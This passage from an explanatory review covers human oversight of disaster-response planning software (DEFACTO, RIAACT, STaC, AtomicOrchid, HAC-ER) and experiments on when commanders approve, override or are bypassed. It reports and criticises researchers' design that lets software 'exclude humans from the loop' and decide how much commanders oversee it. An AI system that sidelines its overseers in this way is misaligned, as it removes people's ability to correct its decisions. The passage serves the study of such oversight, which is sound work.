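They judged the totals for four and six engines comparable and ruled out a lack of orders. The totals were comparable for volunteer 2, and for volunteer 3 in the "engine, then person" runs. But in the "team, then person" runs, volunteer 3's total fell by half, from 116 to 58, so a lack of orders may well have been part of the problem there.

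Their explanation was that the volunteers spread the engines too thinly. In the shared arrangements, fewer engines went to each fire when there were six than when there were four, and a fire takes longer to put out with fewer engines. This plausibly explains how the buildings were lost, but not why someone with two extra engines would send fewer to each fire.

Chance may have played a part too, since each result averages just three runs by one person. But the drop appeared in four of the six cases where a volunteer shared the work, so one bad session probably doesn't explain it. A larger doubt is that the volunteers worked without DEFACTO's three-dimensional view, which the researchers switched off so that skill at navigating wouldn't affect the scores. In a separate test, 20 people who knew the USC campus found a particular building in 17.1 seconds on average with the 3D view and 29.3 with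 the flat map. When two buildings caught fire, 90% of the participants changed their allocation of engines after seeing it in 3D. Nobody measured whether the new allocations were better, but the three volunteers might have made different choices with the 3D view.

Schurr and colleagues found that no arrangement was best for every person and every team size, and concluded that the software must be flexible. But they fixed the arrangement before each run, so the experiment can't show that the software would choose one well. They suggested estimating a commander's skill from a trial with about four engines and using the estimate to pick an arrangement for larger teams. But Volunteer 3 would have passed such a trial and then done worse than the proxies with a larger team.

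### RIAACT: when the person and the software disagree

The office model assumed that a user who answered was right. After the DEFACTO experiments, the researchers could no longer assume this about a commander, but they couldn't let the software ignore the commander either. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe therefore added disagreement to the model in *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time, 2008).

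In RIAACT, either the person or the software holds a decision, and whoever holds it can decide or transfer it to the other. A decision is inconsistent if the software made it and the person disagrees, or if the person made it and the software predicts that it would substantially reduce the team's results. If the software has too little information to make that prediction, it treats the person's decision as consistent. The team can carry out an inconsistent decision anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. It earns nothing for a decision carried out after the deadline, so a long argument may be worse than a poor decision. RIAACT plans whether to try to resolve the disagreement but does not specify how the person and the software would do so.

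Timing matters here to the second. Earlier planners divided time into steps, so they could miss the moment to act if the steps were long and had too many situations to consider if the steps were short. Friday's planner had to consider 2,800 situations for a single meeting, mostly because it divided time so finely. RIAACT instead calculates the value of each action as a continuous function of the time remaining, and switches when another action becomes more valuable.

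In one test, resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. The resulting plan left a decision with the person if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise transferred it to the software. If the person objected to the software's decision with at least 14.8 seconds left, the team tried to resolve the disagreement. With less time, the team carried out the software's decision anyway.

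Schurr and colleagues then ran RIAACT inside DEFACTO with six engines and a simulated person. At the start of each run, the person had already made a decision that the software objected to, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The objection was useful half the time. RIAACT saved more of the ten buildings that could be saved than always accepting the person's decision or always rejecting it. The researchers ran 50 trials in each of five settings, with the average time to resolve the disagreement ranging from 3 to 12 seconds. RIAACT's advantage shrank as this time grew, because the team was less likely to finish before the deadline. With an average of 3 seconds, the team would almost always finish in time, but with an average of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of two, it would do so in only about one attempt in 20. RIAACT's advantage in the 12-second setting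 was small but still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

The 2008 paper sets the reward for a person's decision at 6 if the software agrees with it and 7.5 if it doesn't, which would make resolving the disagreement pointless. This is probably a misprint, since the 2009 version of RIAACT sets the reward for an agreed decision at 10.

The 2009 version, in *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains*, also added interruptible actions. In the 2008 model, a team that began resolving a disagreement had to finish, even if the deadline passed. With interruptible actions, a team with 8.7 seconds left could try to resolve the disagreement for a few seconds, stop if it wasn't making progress, and still carry out the person's decision in time. This makes it much less risky to start a discussion that may run long.

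The 2008 tests show that the planning method works if its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about commanders, because they used a simulated person whose response times were drawn from a distribution and who never had to understand an objection. No one has tested whether a real commander could settle a disagreement with the software in nine seconds while also talking on the radio.

### Letting software leave the commander out

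Schurr and colleagues wrote that a team of proxies could limit the commander's part and "may in extreme cases exclude humans from the loop". The obvious objection is that such software decides how much humans oversee it. A commander can't object to a decision without knowing that the software has made it. The software also relies on its own estimate of how good its decisions are, and that estimate is least reliable when its information about the situation is wrong. London's computer listed free ambulances as busy, and if it had used the same records to judge whether to consult an allocator, it would not have consulted one.

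*The Future of Disaster Response* argued that people must be able to make the critical decisions wherever software could cause physical, financial or psychological harm, and that some decisions belong to people for moral or political reasons. The researchers still allowed the software to exclude the commander, because some teams in their experiments saved more buildings when nobody intervened. A commander has the overall picture but can't have an accurate, up-to-date view of what every engine is facing. If intervention also made the results worse at a real fire, insisting on it could lead to deaths.

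This is a reasonable argument for letting software assign engines to burning buildings, but a weak one for letting it decide when to exclude a commander, because the evidence comes from three volunteers with a flat map and a simulated person. The score also counted only buildings, so a commander who held an engine back to protect its crew would have appeared to make the response worse.

The office system partly addressed this by letting users forbid Friday from acting alone in situations they specified. Some required it to ask whenever they were in their office at meeting time. The planner then considered only sequences that obeyed these rules. When Scerri and colleagues combined ten rules from different users, the rules eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the meeting planner. The DEFACTO reports describe nothing similar for commanders, although STaC, a later system for field exercises,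 had people write the strategy before software assigned the crews.

A commander could use such a rule to reserve the decision on any order that sends a crew beneath an unsupported wall. The software would then have to wait for the commander's answer, even if it calculated that it should go ahead after 13.3 seconds. If the commander was busy, the crew would stand idle and someone under the rubble might die during the wait, but the commander would have accepted that risk in advance.

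## The DARPA field exercises: people write the strategy, software assigns the crews

In the field exercises of the Coordinators programme, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded, people wrote a strategy for the whole response beforehand, and software then assigned the field workers as reports came in. People decided far more in advance this way than they do with a rule that reserves certain orders for the commander. In the last three exercises, a team working this way scored about a quarter more points than a well-trained team with radios.

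### From military schedules to a simulated disaster

DARPA started the programme for soldiers. *Software System Manages Schedules for Troops*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes three units about to attack together when one falls behind. Each unit carries software that holds the mission plan, and the late unit's software contacts the others to set a new time. Tom Wagner, the programme's manager, wanted soldiers to choose among options the software generated. Later versions would work more like DEFACTO, estimating how long a soldier would take to answer before deciding whether to ask.

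Honeywell, the research institute SRI International and USC's Information Sciences Institute each led a group, and for two years DARPA compared their systems on computer-generated problems. *Coordination of Highly Contingent Plans* (Musliner, Durfee and colleagues, 2007) describes Honeywell's approach, in which the program works out possible futures and picks an action for each. The number of futures grows exponentially, so the program explores only the most promising ones. USC's program made only simple changes of plan whose effects it could estimate accurately. According to USC Viterbi's *ISI Software to Blow Away the Fog of War Excels in Trials* (2007), DARPA gave the USC group a plaque in 2006 for its system's "unmatched performance".

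The group then had to prepare for exercises with real people and soon decided that this program wouldn't be good enough. In *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues explain that people couldn't make sense of the computer-generated problems, whereas the field problems involved distance, time and risk, which everyone has some feel for. A team could devise a sophisticated strategy in an hour of brainstorming, and the program couldn't produce anything comparable.

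General-purpose planning programs of the time did no better. The researchers gave them much easier versions of the exercise, with every injury and fault known from the start, no deadlines and nothing going wrong. Only two of the programs solved any of them, and neither could handle more than five sites, while the later exercises had 15.

### Ninety minutes in a park

Each team had eight field workers and two commanders, who stayed at a base. Three workers specialized in gas, power or water, one specialized in medicine, and the other four did surveys and minor repairs. The workers walked between sites on park paths that stood for roads. The team earned points for repairing utilities and for getting injured people to a hospital or a working clinic before each person's deadline. A scenario contained more than 100 possible repairs and rescues, which took over 400 separate actions, and no team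 could finish them all in the 90 minutes.

The rules forced people to work together. Nobody could survey a site until someone had shut off its gas and power. Clearing a road block took two workers. Loading a critically injured person also took two, unless the medical specialist was there. Some repairs were certain to succeed with a kit from a warehouse, but a worker could carry only one kit or one casualty at a time. The team could open a clinic only after repairing the main stations and every substation at the clinic's site. This kept many workers away from rescues, but afterwards the team could take casualties to the clinic instead of a hospital that might be much further away.

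DARPA hired independent evaluators, who chose the scenarios. A day before each exercise, they gave each team the map, the points for every type of rescue and repair, the chance that each repair would fail, and ranges for travel times and for the number of injured at each site. Teams learned the actual injuries and faults only when a worker surveyed the site. During a survey, the worker could also be injured or the vehicle could break down. After finishing a repair, the worker called the evaluators to find out whether it had succeeded.

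Three teams competed in the later exercises. One had only radios, while the other two also carried rugged tablets with planning software, one team using USC's system and the other a rival's. Every team trained for a week, including three days of full practice scenarios. A retired US Marines commander also coached the radio team on running a command centre, so it was a fairly strong opponent.

Its commanders had realised they couldn't make detailed decisions for eight people, so they split the workers into small groups, gave each group a route and a kind of work, and let the workers decide how to do it. One commander pieced together the situation from radio reports and the other gave the orders. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination* (Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez) illustrates the difficulty with a worker who reports a power fault at Site 2. The commander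 sends the power specialist. Before the specialist arrives, the worker tries a repair that is likely to fail, but it succeeds. The commander now has to remember to tell the specialist to skip Site 2, while the other workers are calling in with their own reports.

Commanders sometimes forgot, and they could take several minutes to collect the facts, decide and pass on the orders. The USC researchers thought that software could do this in seconds, though it would understand a much narrower range of strategies than people can invent. They bet that faster execution would more than make up for the narrower range.

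### Writing a strategy in STaC

Their system is called STaC, short for subteams, tasks and constraints. A STaC strategy is an ordered list of threads. Each thread specifies a group of workers, the work they should do, where they should do it and any limits on it. Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez give an example with five workers, A1 to A5, and five locations, *a* to *e*.

| Thread | Workers | Work, in order |
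|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Survey *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* |
| 2 | A2, A3 | Repair gas at *a* and *b* |
| 3 | A4, A5 | Repair power at *c* and *d* |
| 4 | A1, A4 | Repair water at *a* and *b* |
| 5 | A2, A3, A5 | Rescue the injured at *a*, *b* and *c*, with at most six drop-offs |
| 6 | A1 to A5 | Rescue the critically injured at *d* and *e* |

Each worker goes down the list and joins every thread that includes them, so A1 surveys, then repairs water, then rescues people. Threads 1, 2 and 3 run in parallel, and whoever wrote the strategy expects them to finish at about the same time. The workers then form new groups. Thread 5 has a limit of six drop-offs, so the rescuers then move on to other places where people need them, even if some injured remain.

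The strategy assigns people to kinds of work because nobody knows at the time of writing whether location *b* has injured people or a broken gas supply. If A1 surveys *b* and finds no damage, A2 and A3 can skip it.

A thread can also depend on the time left. In another example from the USC group, the gas and power specialists do all the work at a site except water repairs while more than ten minutes remain. After that, they only rescue the injured.

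The strategies in the exercises were longer. In one, three groups first repaired the main stations for gas, power and water, while one of the two remaining workers shut off utilities at the sites and the other began the most urgent rescues. Everyone then worked together to get the clinics running. After that, they split again into three groups that did only high-value repairs and a medical group that rescued only high-value critical cases. As the deadline approached, they formed two large groups that only rescued people.

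### Who stays and who moves on

While the team carries out a strategy, the software has to keep deciding how many of the workers at a site it still needs there. For this it calculates a total capability requirement, a list of the skills that the remaining work at a task calls for, with the place and the number of people for each. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. Start from the individual actions that would complete the task and note the skill each one needs. Combine these into a list for the whole task, including anything that has to happen first or at another place. Switching on a power substation, for example, may take one worker there and another at the main station at the same moment.
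2. Remove whatever the strategy forbids. In thread 2, a broken power line at *a* drops out because the thread covers only gas.
3. For each skill still on the list, find the largest number of workers that any single job needs at once.
4. Go through every possible group of the workers assigned to the task, and keep the smallest one that has enough of each skill.
5. If several groups are equally small, keep the one whose skills are easiest to replace.
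6. Release everyone else to the next item in the strategy.

Suppose A2 and A3 are due to repair gas at *a*, and the survey finds two faults there that one person with minor gas skills can fix in turn (the details are invented). To decide who stays, the software adds up the value of each worker's skills. A skill's value is one divided by the number of workers who have it, so if four of the five workers can do minor gas repairs, that skill is worth 0.25. Only A2 can do major gas repairs, worth 1, and A3 is one of two who can do minor power repairs, worth 0.5. A2's total is 1.25 and A3's is 0.75, so A3 stays and A2 goes on to *b*.

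Even with all eight workers at one site, there are only 255 groups to compare, so the software can repeat the calculation whenever someone finishes a repair or loads a casualty. Before a site is surveyed, the software assumes a reasonable upper limit on the skills it might need, then replaces that estimate with the actual needs when the results come in.

The calculation covers only the current task, so it can hold a worker at one site when a later thread will badly need that person. The preference for releasing people with rare skills only partly prevents this. Maheswaran and colleagues listed this problem first among the things they wanted to improve.

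A smaller planner then assigns jobs to the remaining workers. For repairs, it runs many quick simulations in which idle workers take random jobs they can do, and repairs succeed or fail according to the known probabilities. Each set of simulations produces a rule book that gives the next assignments for every situation that came up. The planner scores each rule book by how long workers stand idle, and uses the best. It typically had five seconds for this, because someone who had just finished a survey was waiting for their next assignment.

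Rescues followed a few simple rules. If a worker's partner was on the way to help load a critically injured person, the software compared how long the partner would take to arrive with how long the worker would need to take a less seriously injured person to safety and come back. If the partner would take longer, the worker made the trip alone first. Otherwise the worker waited.

These small planners could ignore the rest of the disaster because the strategy had already divided it into separate pieces. This made the problem manageable for a computer, but the people who wrote the strategy had to notice when work at one site would interfere with work at another.

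### Who made the six decisions

In the collapsed apartment block of the first section, someone had to make six decisions, and in the STaC exercises they fell to people and software like this:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Set the objectives | The evaluators fixed the points, and the people who wrote the strategy chose which work to attempt |
| Rank them | The same people, through the order of the threads and the limits in them |
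| Allocate the crews | People chose the groups, and the software chose who stayed at each site and who did which job |
| Schedule them | People set the order of the work, and the software decided when each worker moved on |
| Release the order | The software |
| Stop or change the order | The software changed assignments, but nobody could change the strategy |

Individual assignments were probably made at something closest to level 7 on the ten-point scale, where software acts and then informs the person. The USC papers describe no step at which a commander approved or vetoed an assignment, and argue that a human planning during the exercise would have become a bottleneck. The two commanders could follow the whole operation on their screens and had radios, so they could presumably have called a worker back.

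People still had a good deal of control over the assignments, but they used it in advance. They could write a thread for every site and name one worker for each if they didn't trust the software with power repairs, or put all eight workers in one thread and leave the details to the software if they did. With DEFACTO, the question of who should decide came up with each task, while a STaC strategy settled it for the entire exercise.

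### Losing in Rome, winning in Herndon

The first exercises took place in the city of Rome, New York, with a simpler version of the language. It treated the entire team as one group with a list of sites to visit, and couldn't limit the kind of work people did at a site. The USC team stayed competitive with the radio team but lost two of the three scenarios. (The same papers also say that there were only two exercises in Rome, in which case the system may have lost both.)

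The radio team had been using strategies that the simpler language couldn't express. Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues (2010) report in *Real-Time Multi-Agent Planning and Scheduling in Dynamic Uncertain Domains* that the team executed its strategies less well than the software did, but chose from a far more sophisticated range of them. The researchers added subgroups and limits to the language after watching the team, talking to experts and running many simulations.

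With the richer language, the USC team beat the radio team by 26, 26 and 24 percent in the three scenarios at a park in Herndon, Virginia. The change of language is a plausible reason for the turnaround, but the setting and scenarios had also changed, and the researchers had more time to work on everything else.

The team with the rival software scored below the radio team every time, though its exact results remain unpublished. The rival software was probably the system described in *Distributed Scheduling Agents for Disaster Response* (Barbulescu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010). Its designers assumed that no single program could have information about the whole problem, and each worker's program negotiated with the others as an equal. Barbulescu and colleagues found that performance in the field depended heavily on giving the programs "strong initial strategic guidance". People therefore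 had to supply a strategy for this system too, although its design was quite different.

Some of USC's advantage over the radio commanders may have come from better information instead of better assignments. USC's tablets had GPS and passed on what workers found, while the radio commanders had to piece together the same information from calls. But the rival team also carried tablets and still lost to the radio commanders, so the equipment can't have been enough by itself.

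### The strategy's share and the software's

A 26 percent advantage could come from a better strategy or from better execution of an ordinary one. To separate the two, the researchers replayed the Herndon scenarios in simulation, using average times from the real exercises and the same accidents and repair failures. Simulating the strategies the USC team had used produced scores within 4 percent of the field results.

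They then tried much cruder strategies, in which the team opened zero, one or two clinics and worked as one, two or four groups. This made nine strategies for each scenario. Each group went to the most valuable remaining site and did everything there before moving on. All of these strategies scored worse than the one from the field. The software was the same in each case, so the difference came from what people had written, mostly the limits that stopped workers from doing low-value jobs or staying too long at one site.

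More surprisingly, the researchers simulated 12 crude strategies that opened at least one clinic in the first two scenarios, and 11 of them outscored the radio team. The radio team's strategies were cleverer. In one scenario, for instance, it had its least skilled worker do nothing but fetch repair parts. But its commanders lost time carrying the strategies out, because workers had to wait when several called at once, and because the commanders sometimes sent people to sites that didn't need them.

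This is good but not conclusive evidence that the software's execution helped a lot. The obvious test would be to give the radio team's strategy to the software and see how much the score improved. That wasn't possible because the radio team never had to write its strategies down, and the researchers knew about them only from informal conversations.

The third scenario gave more weight to rescues, and none of the crude strategies would have beaten the radio team in it. Workers who rescued everyone at one site before going to the next arrived too late for urgent cases elsewhere. Under the strategy from the field, workers went round the sites several times, rescuing the most urgent cases first.

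In another set of simulations, the researchers kept the human strategy and the method for releasing workers, but replaced the small planners with very basic ones. Workers chose repairs at random, and rescued whoever had the earliest deadline without ever waiting for a partner. Compared with this version, the full system scored 5.8, 8.4 and 24.8 percent higher in the three scenarios. Combining these figures with the field results gives a rough idea of what was left without the better planners:

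| Herndon scenario | Lead over the radio team, full system | Approximate lead with basic planners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 24% | None |

In the first two scenarios, most of the lead came from the strategy and the way the software moved people between sites. In the third, it also depended on a few rules about when a worker should wait for a second worker to help. Without those rules, workers drove off with people who could have waited and left critically injured people who were worth more points and had less time. Even a commander with an excellent strategy would have lost the whole lead, because the strategy didn't cover when to wait.

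### A strategy nobody could change

These results come from three scenarios in one park, with one team of each kind. Nobody was in danger, and an evaluator decided whether a repair had worked. The teams also knew the point values in advance, so they never had to decide, as a real commander would, how many repaired substations are worth one critically injured person.

It is also unclear how much help the people who wrote the strategies had. The researchers say they used constraints to rule out tasks "that we deemed not worthwhile", which suggests that the people who built STaC helped write its strategies. The researchers also tested strategies in simulation before each exercise. An incident commander who had learned the language a week earlier might well have done worse.

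The most serious limitation for real emergencies is that nobody could change the strategy once the exercise had begun. Suppose in the six-thread example the surveys find twelve people at *a* who need rescuing soon, and hardly anyone at *c*. The software would still apply the limit of six drop-offs, which made sense the day before, and send rescuers away from people they could have saved. The commander could see this on the screen and perhaps redirect someone by radio, but the software would keep assigning everyone else according to the old strategy.

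Letting the commander edit the strategy would not have been enough, because people find it hard to predict what an edit will do. A single thread is easy to understand, but the outcome of six threads depends on who finishes first and what the surveys find. The researchers had to simulate their own strategies to see how they would unfold, and each simulation took 20 minutes. They could run only a few before an exercise, and a single run during it would have taken more than a fifth of the time. They proposed faster, less detailed simulations so that a commander could compare changes during the work. They also suggested that the software, like DEFACTO, consult people about a critical assignment when they had time to answer.

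This makes STaC's division of work riskier than the scores suggest. The software could adapt quickly to anything the strategy had allowed for, including the road blocks, breakdowns and injured workers that were common in the exercises. But the evaluators had told the teams what kinds of surprise to expect, and the number of injured always stayed within the range announced the day before. Nobody tested what happens when the strategy rests on a wrong assumption, which is when a team most needs its commander.

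### GICoordinator: the same idea for an incident commander

Researchers at Kyoto University, working with Pedro Szekely of the USC group, later adapted STaC's threads for urban search and rescue in GICoordinator, the map-based assistant from the first section. In *Data Model of the Strategic Action Planning and Scheduling Problem*, Nourjou, Szekely and colleagues describe GICoordinator much as the USC group had described STaC, as a way to encode a commander's intuition so that software can use it.

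*Analyze the Action Planning Problem in Disaster Responder Teams*, by Nourjou and Hatayama, describes a version in which each thread has a rank showing its importance relative to the others, a group of field units, a set of task types and a set of places on the map. The software adds up all the tasks of one type in one area, such as the buildings in a city block that still need searching, instead of working with individual victims or rooms. It also estimates how many rescue tasks the search will reveal.

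Nourjou and Hatayama chose these totals because a commander has a broad but uncertain picture of the disaster, while units on the spot know their own surroundings accurately. The software therefore tells a unit which thread it belongs to, and the unit makes its own tactical plan. STaC, by contrast, chose the specific repair or casualty for each worker. The Kyoto way of dividing decisions is probably safer at a collapsed building, because rescuers can notice warning signs that the software can't detect, such as a creaking wall.

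Unlike the people who wrote STaC strategies, GICoordinator's commander could revise the strategy during the response. While searching for the best plan, the software would also estimate when the work would finish, which could help the commander decide whether to refine the strategy or write a different one. Nourjou and colleagues don't say how long this search would take for a city after an earthquake. A commander could use it during a response only if it ran much faster than STaC's 20-minute simulations.

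## AtomicOrchid: approving each assignment compared with supervising

In the Coordinators exercises, software sent its orders straight to the workers, so the results can't show whether having a person approve each order first would have helped. Researchers at the universities of Nottingham, Southampton and Oxford studied this with AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game in which players rescue targets from a simulated radioactive cloud. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes three versions of the game. The base version had no planning software. In the on-the-loop version, software gave the players their tasks while headquarters watched. In the in-the-loop version, headquarters had to approve each task before the players received it.

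### Eight players and a cloud

The players, mostly students, used smartphones and played for 30 minutes on a university campus, in an area 400 metres square that included a lake. Each session had eight players, with two medics, two firefighters, two soldiers and two transporters. The targets existed only on the map, and each type had to be carried by a particular pair of roles. For example, a victim required a medic and a firefighter, and fuel required a soldier and a firefighter. The two players had to meet at the target and take it to a drop-off zone before the cloud covered the area.

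Each player started with 100 health points and lost 0.02 points a second for each unit of radiation. Radiation ranged from 0 to 100, so a player with full health would die in the game after 50 seconds at the highest level. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud. Players had a reading only for the spot where they stood, and relied on headquarters to tell them where not to go.

The players ran, screamed and made mistakes. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues argue in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* that a game like this tests planning software better than a computer simulation does, because simulated responders follow instructions perfectly.

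### How the planner paired people up

The planner used a multi-agent Markov decision process, a model of a team acting step by step when the results depend partly on chance. Each state of the model specifies the radiation at every point on a grid, each player's health, position and task, and the location of each target. At each step, a player can stay put, move to a neighbouring square or work on a target. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, since the wind may change or a tired player may not reach the planned position. It adds to the team's reward for each target delivered, subtracts a penalty if a player is hurt, and subtracts a small amount for every action.

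If a plan prescribes the joint action *a* in state *s*, the value of being in that state is

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next, and the sum is over all possible next states. The best plan is the one with the highest value from the starting state. No computer could find it exactly, because eight players and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares give more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states.

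The planner therefore assigned tasks first and worked out routes afterwards. For every pair with the right roles for a target, it simulated the rescue many times, along with what the team might do next, and averaged the results. It then chose the combination of pairs with the highest total value, without using any player or target twice. After that, it planned each player's route separately to avoid the radiation.

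Suppose one player of each role is free, and the simulations give these values (the figures are invented):

| Target | Pair | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Medic and firefighter | 9 |
| Food store | Soldier and transporter | 2 |
| Animal | Medic and transporter | 7 |
| Fuel | Soldier and firefighter | 6 |

The victim is the most valuable target, but rescuing the victim leaves only the soldier and the transporter for the food store, and the two targets together are worth 11. The animal and the fuel together are worth 13, so the planner picks those. If the medic and the firefighter have just brought in a target together, the plan splits them up.

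Players could refuse a task by pressing a button. The planner then deleted every pair that included that player for that target and solved the problem again. If the firefighter refuses the fuel, the best remaining total is 11, for the victim and the food store, and all four players get new orders.

### Playing with and without the planner

Ramchurn and colleagues ran one session without the planner and two in which it sent tasks directly to the players.

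| | Without planner | With planner, first session | With planner, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |

One player died in the session without the planner. Headquarters gave 43 orders about tasks in that session, but the players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players carried out the other six rescues on their own initiative. The planner was thus being compared with a headquarters that had little influence on the players, and its staff said afterwards that they had too much to keep track of. When the planner handled the tasks, headquarters mostly gave safety advice, with 52 of its 68 instructions in those two sessions covering things like getting around the cloud.

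The differences are large, but the comparison relies on only one session without the planner. Every session had new players, so the eight players in that session may have been slower or more reckless than the others. A different member of the research team ran headquarters each time, which prevented any one person from improving with practice but meant that no commander was a neutral outsider. The planner also did well in computer simulations, completing 71% of the tasks with every responder alive. When simulated responders each took the nearest task they could do, they completed 41% and all died.

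### Why players refused to split up

The two sessions with the planner seem to be the ones Fischer and colleagues call the on-the-loop trial. The software issued 51 assignments, and both players pressed "accept" for 24 of them. But players often carried out a task without pressing anything. *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) reports that, judged by their actions, players followed 30 of the 51. Whether they followed an assignment depended mostly on whether it would split up the pair they were already in.

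| What the order required | Orders | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new task for an existing pair | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| New partners after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Dropping a task already under way | 18 | 4 (22%) |

Players refused 11 orders outright, and all 11 would have split a pair or joined people who were far apart. The two partners were 12 metres apart on average in the orders players accepted and 86 metres apart in those they refused.

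Two minutes of one player's game show how this came about. The software sent him to target 44 with one partner, then with a second, then with the first again, all within 99 seconds. He and the second partner refused the third order and kept walking. Two more orders arrived in the next 21 seconds, each with a different target and a different partner. "Do they know we are already on the task?" the second partner asked. They argued about what to do, and eventually the player walked off to find his latest partner.

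Each change presumably improved the planner's total at the time, but the model didn't account for the burden of changing partners. Players had to find a stranger on a map by initials and walk away from someone they had been working with, which felt rude. Another player, ordered to join a partner she couldn't see, paced back and forth beside her old group until someone told her that the new partner was looking for her. By the time they met, two minutes later, the software had given the partner another task.

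Refusing a task also had effects that the players couldn't see. About a quarter of the planner's new plans followed a refusal, and each one could change the orders of people on the other side of the campus, interrupting their tasks for no apparent reason. Refusing also barred players from the refused target for a minute, though some thought it would restore their previous task or get them a different partner for the same target. One pair got so tired of the interruptions that they agreed to ignore the software completely.

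Professional crews might be more obedient, since fire services and armies train people to follow orders. The problem may also be smaller when software assigns whole crews, as it did in London, where each ambulance already had its crew. It matters most when software builds teams from individuals, as STaC also did. A planner could add a penalty for splitting a pair, but someone would have to decide how many points to deduct.

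### Supervising without a stop button

In the on-the-loop version, headquarters could see the software's assignments only one at a time, by clicking on a player. This is closest to level 8 on the ten-point scale of automation, where software acts and informs the person only if asked. Headquarters had no button to change or cancel an assignment, so it could only text every player and rely on the two people concerned to read the message.

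Headquarters sent 16 messages about who should do what, and the players acted on five. Some repeated what the software had already ordered, but five contradicted it. A few of these interventions were worth making. In one case the software had underestimated how fast the players could run, so it calculated that the cloud would reach a target before they could. Headquarters told them to go anyway, and they rescued the target. More often the messages got lost or caused confusion. The people at headquarters said they felt they were supporting the software more than controlling it.

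Stepping in worked less than a third of the time, so the person "on the loop" had much less power than that phrase suggests.

### Buttons for changing the plan

For the in-the-loop version, the researchers gave headquarters a second screen and a second person to use it. The software now produced a plan only when that person pressed a button to request one. Its proposals appeared in a column of pending assignments beside a map, and the operator could do several things with them:

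- **Approve:** one click sent all the pending assignments to the players.
- **Edit:** the operator could drag different players or targets into an assignment. The screen allowed only valid combinations, so nobody could send two medics to fetch fuel.
- **Keep:** a tick box told the planner to leave an assignment alone when it made its next plan.
- **Stop:** this ended an assignment that was already under way.

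Each assignment also had its own message channel, so headquarters no longer had to write to everyone. Players could still press "refuse", but this was now only a request for headquarters to reconsider.

Here is how the two versions compared, with two sessions of each:

| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
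| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of all targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

Fischer and colleagues emphasise the second and third rows, which improved substantially. The last row, the proportion of targets rescued, matters more to anyone waiting for rescue. It hardly changed, even though players in the on-the-loop sessions received far more orders that produced no result.

Approval did spare the players much wasted effort and argument. They received about 1.4 orders for each target they rescued, compared with 2.2 in the on-the-loop sessions. At a real incident, an order that the software withdraws a minute later could send a tired crew across a dangerous site for nothing, so avoiding such orders would be worthwhile even if it saved no more people.

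### One good correction and one bad one

Headquarters changed 11 of the software's 45 proposals and added five assignments of its own. Two of these interventions show the benefits and risks of giving it this power.

In the first, two players were on their way to target 3, but one of them hadn't pressed "accept". The planner's records therefore listed the pair as free, and its next plan assigned them to target 6. The operator was puzzled for a moment, then realised what had happened, ticked "keep" on the existing assignment and asked for another plan. The new plan kept the pair on target 3. The correction took 24 seconds, and the two players never knew about it.

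Missed button presses had also left London's computer with wrong information, but AtomicOrchid's operator could see on the map that the two players were walking towards target 3 and could quickly correct the planner. In the on-the-loop version, the players would have received the new order and had to work out between themselves what to do.

The second intervention came at the start of a session, when all the players were at the drop-off zone. The software proposed four assignments. The operator called the plan stupid and replaced the targets in three of the assignments with those closest to the cloud, telling a colleague "we should get the far ones first". Only one of the three rescues succeeded. Headquarters had to cancel the other two, and two players died trying to reach a target in the cloud.

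The operator's idea made some sense, since the cloud was going to cover those targets first and the others could wait. But the planning software had a forecast of the cloud's movement and had accounted for the risk to the players, and the screen showed none of this. The software checked that the new pairs had the right roles, but not whether they would survive. Fischer and colleagues suggest that it could have commented on the operator's version or simulated the likely result, an idea that later systems have taken further. No one can know how the original plan would have turned out, but it would probably have kept the players further from the cloud.

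### Approving in two seconds

Headquarters approved the other 34 proposals unchanged, sometimes quickly and without discussion. Some of these approvals unnecessarily broke up pairs that a click on "keep" would have held together. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as complacency and connect it with research on automation bias.

They are probably right about some of these cases, but speed alone is poor evidence of inattention. In one episode the operator approved a plan two seconds after it arrived. A minute and a half earlier, the two people at headquarters had agreed that this pair should go to target 36 next, and the software proposed exactly that. The operator only needed to see that the number matched. An approval like this is a real check, because the person already had an independent answer to compare with the software's. Someone who had only a log of the clicks couldn't distinguish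 it from an approval given without looking.

It also suggests that approval is likely to work when people have time to judge each assignment themselves. With four pairs on the map, two people could follow each pair and form a view about its next task. With forty, they would have had to rely on the software's proposal for most pairs, and their approval would have been a much weaker check on it.

Operators could approve every pending assignment with a single click, which probably discouraged careful checking. An operator who wanted to send three good assignments quickly had a reason not to examine the fourth closely.

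### HAC-ER: from public reports to crews' orders

The approval screen became part of a larger prototype called HAC-ER, for Human-Agent Collectives for Emergency Response. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, describe how it would work after an earthquake:

1. Members of the public send in reports, and volunteers label them by type of emergency.
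2. A learning program estimates how reliable each source is and draws a map of where emergencies are likely.
3. Drones fly to the likeliest places, and their operators confirm or correct what is there.
4. The planner proposes which responders should go to the confirmed targets.
5. A commander approves or edits the assignments, and the responders accept them on their phones.

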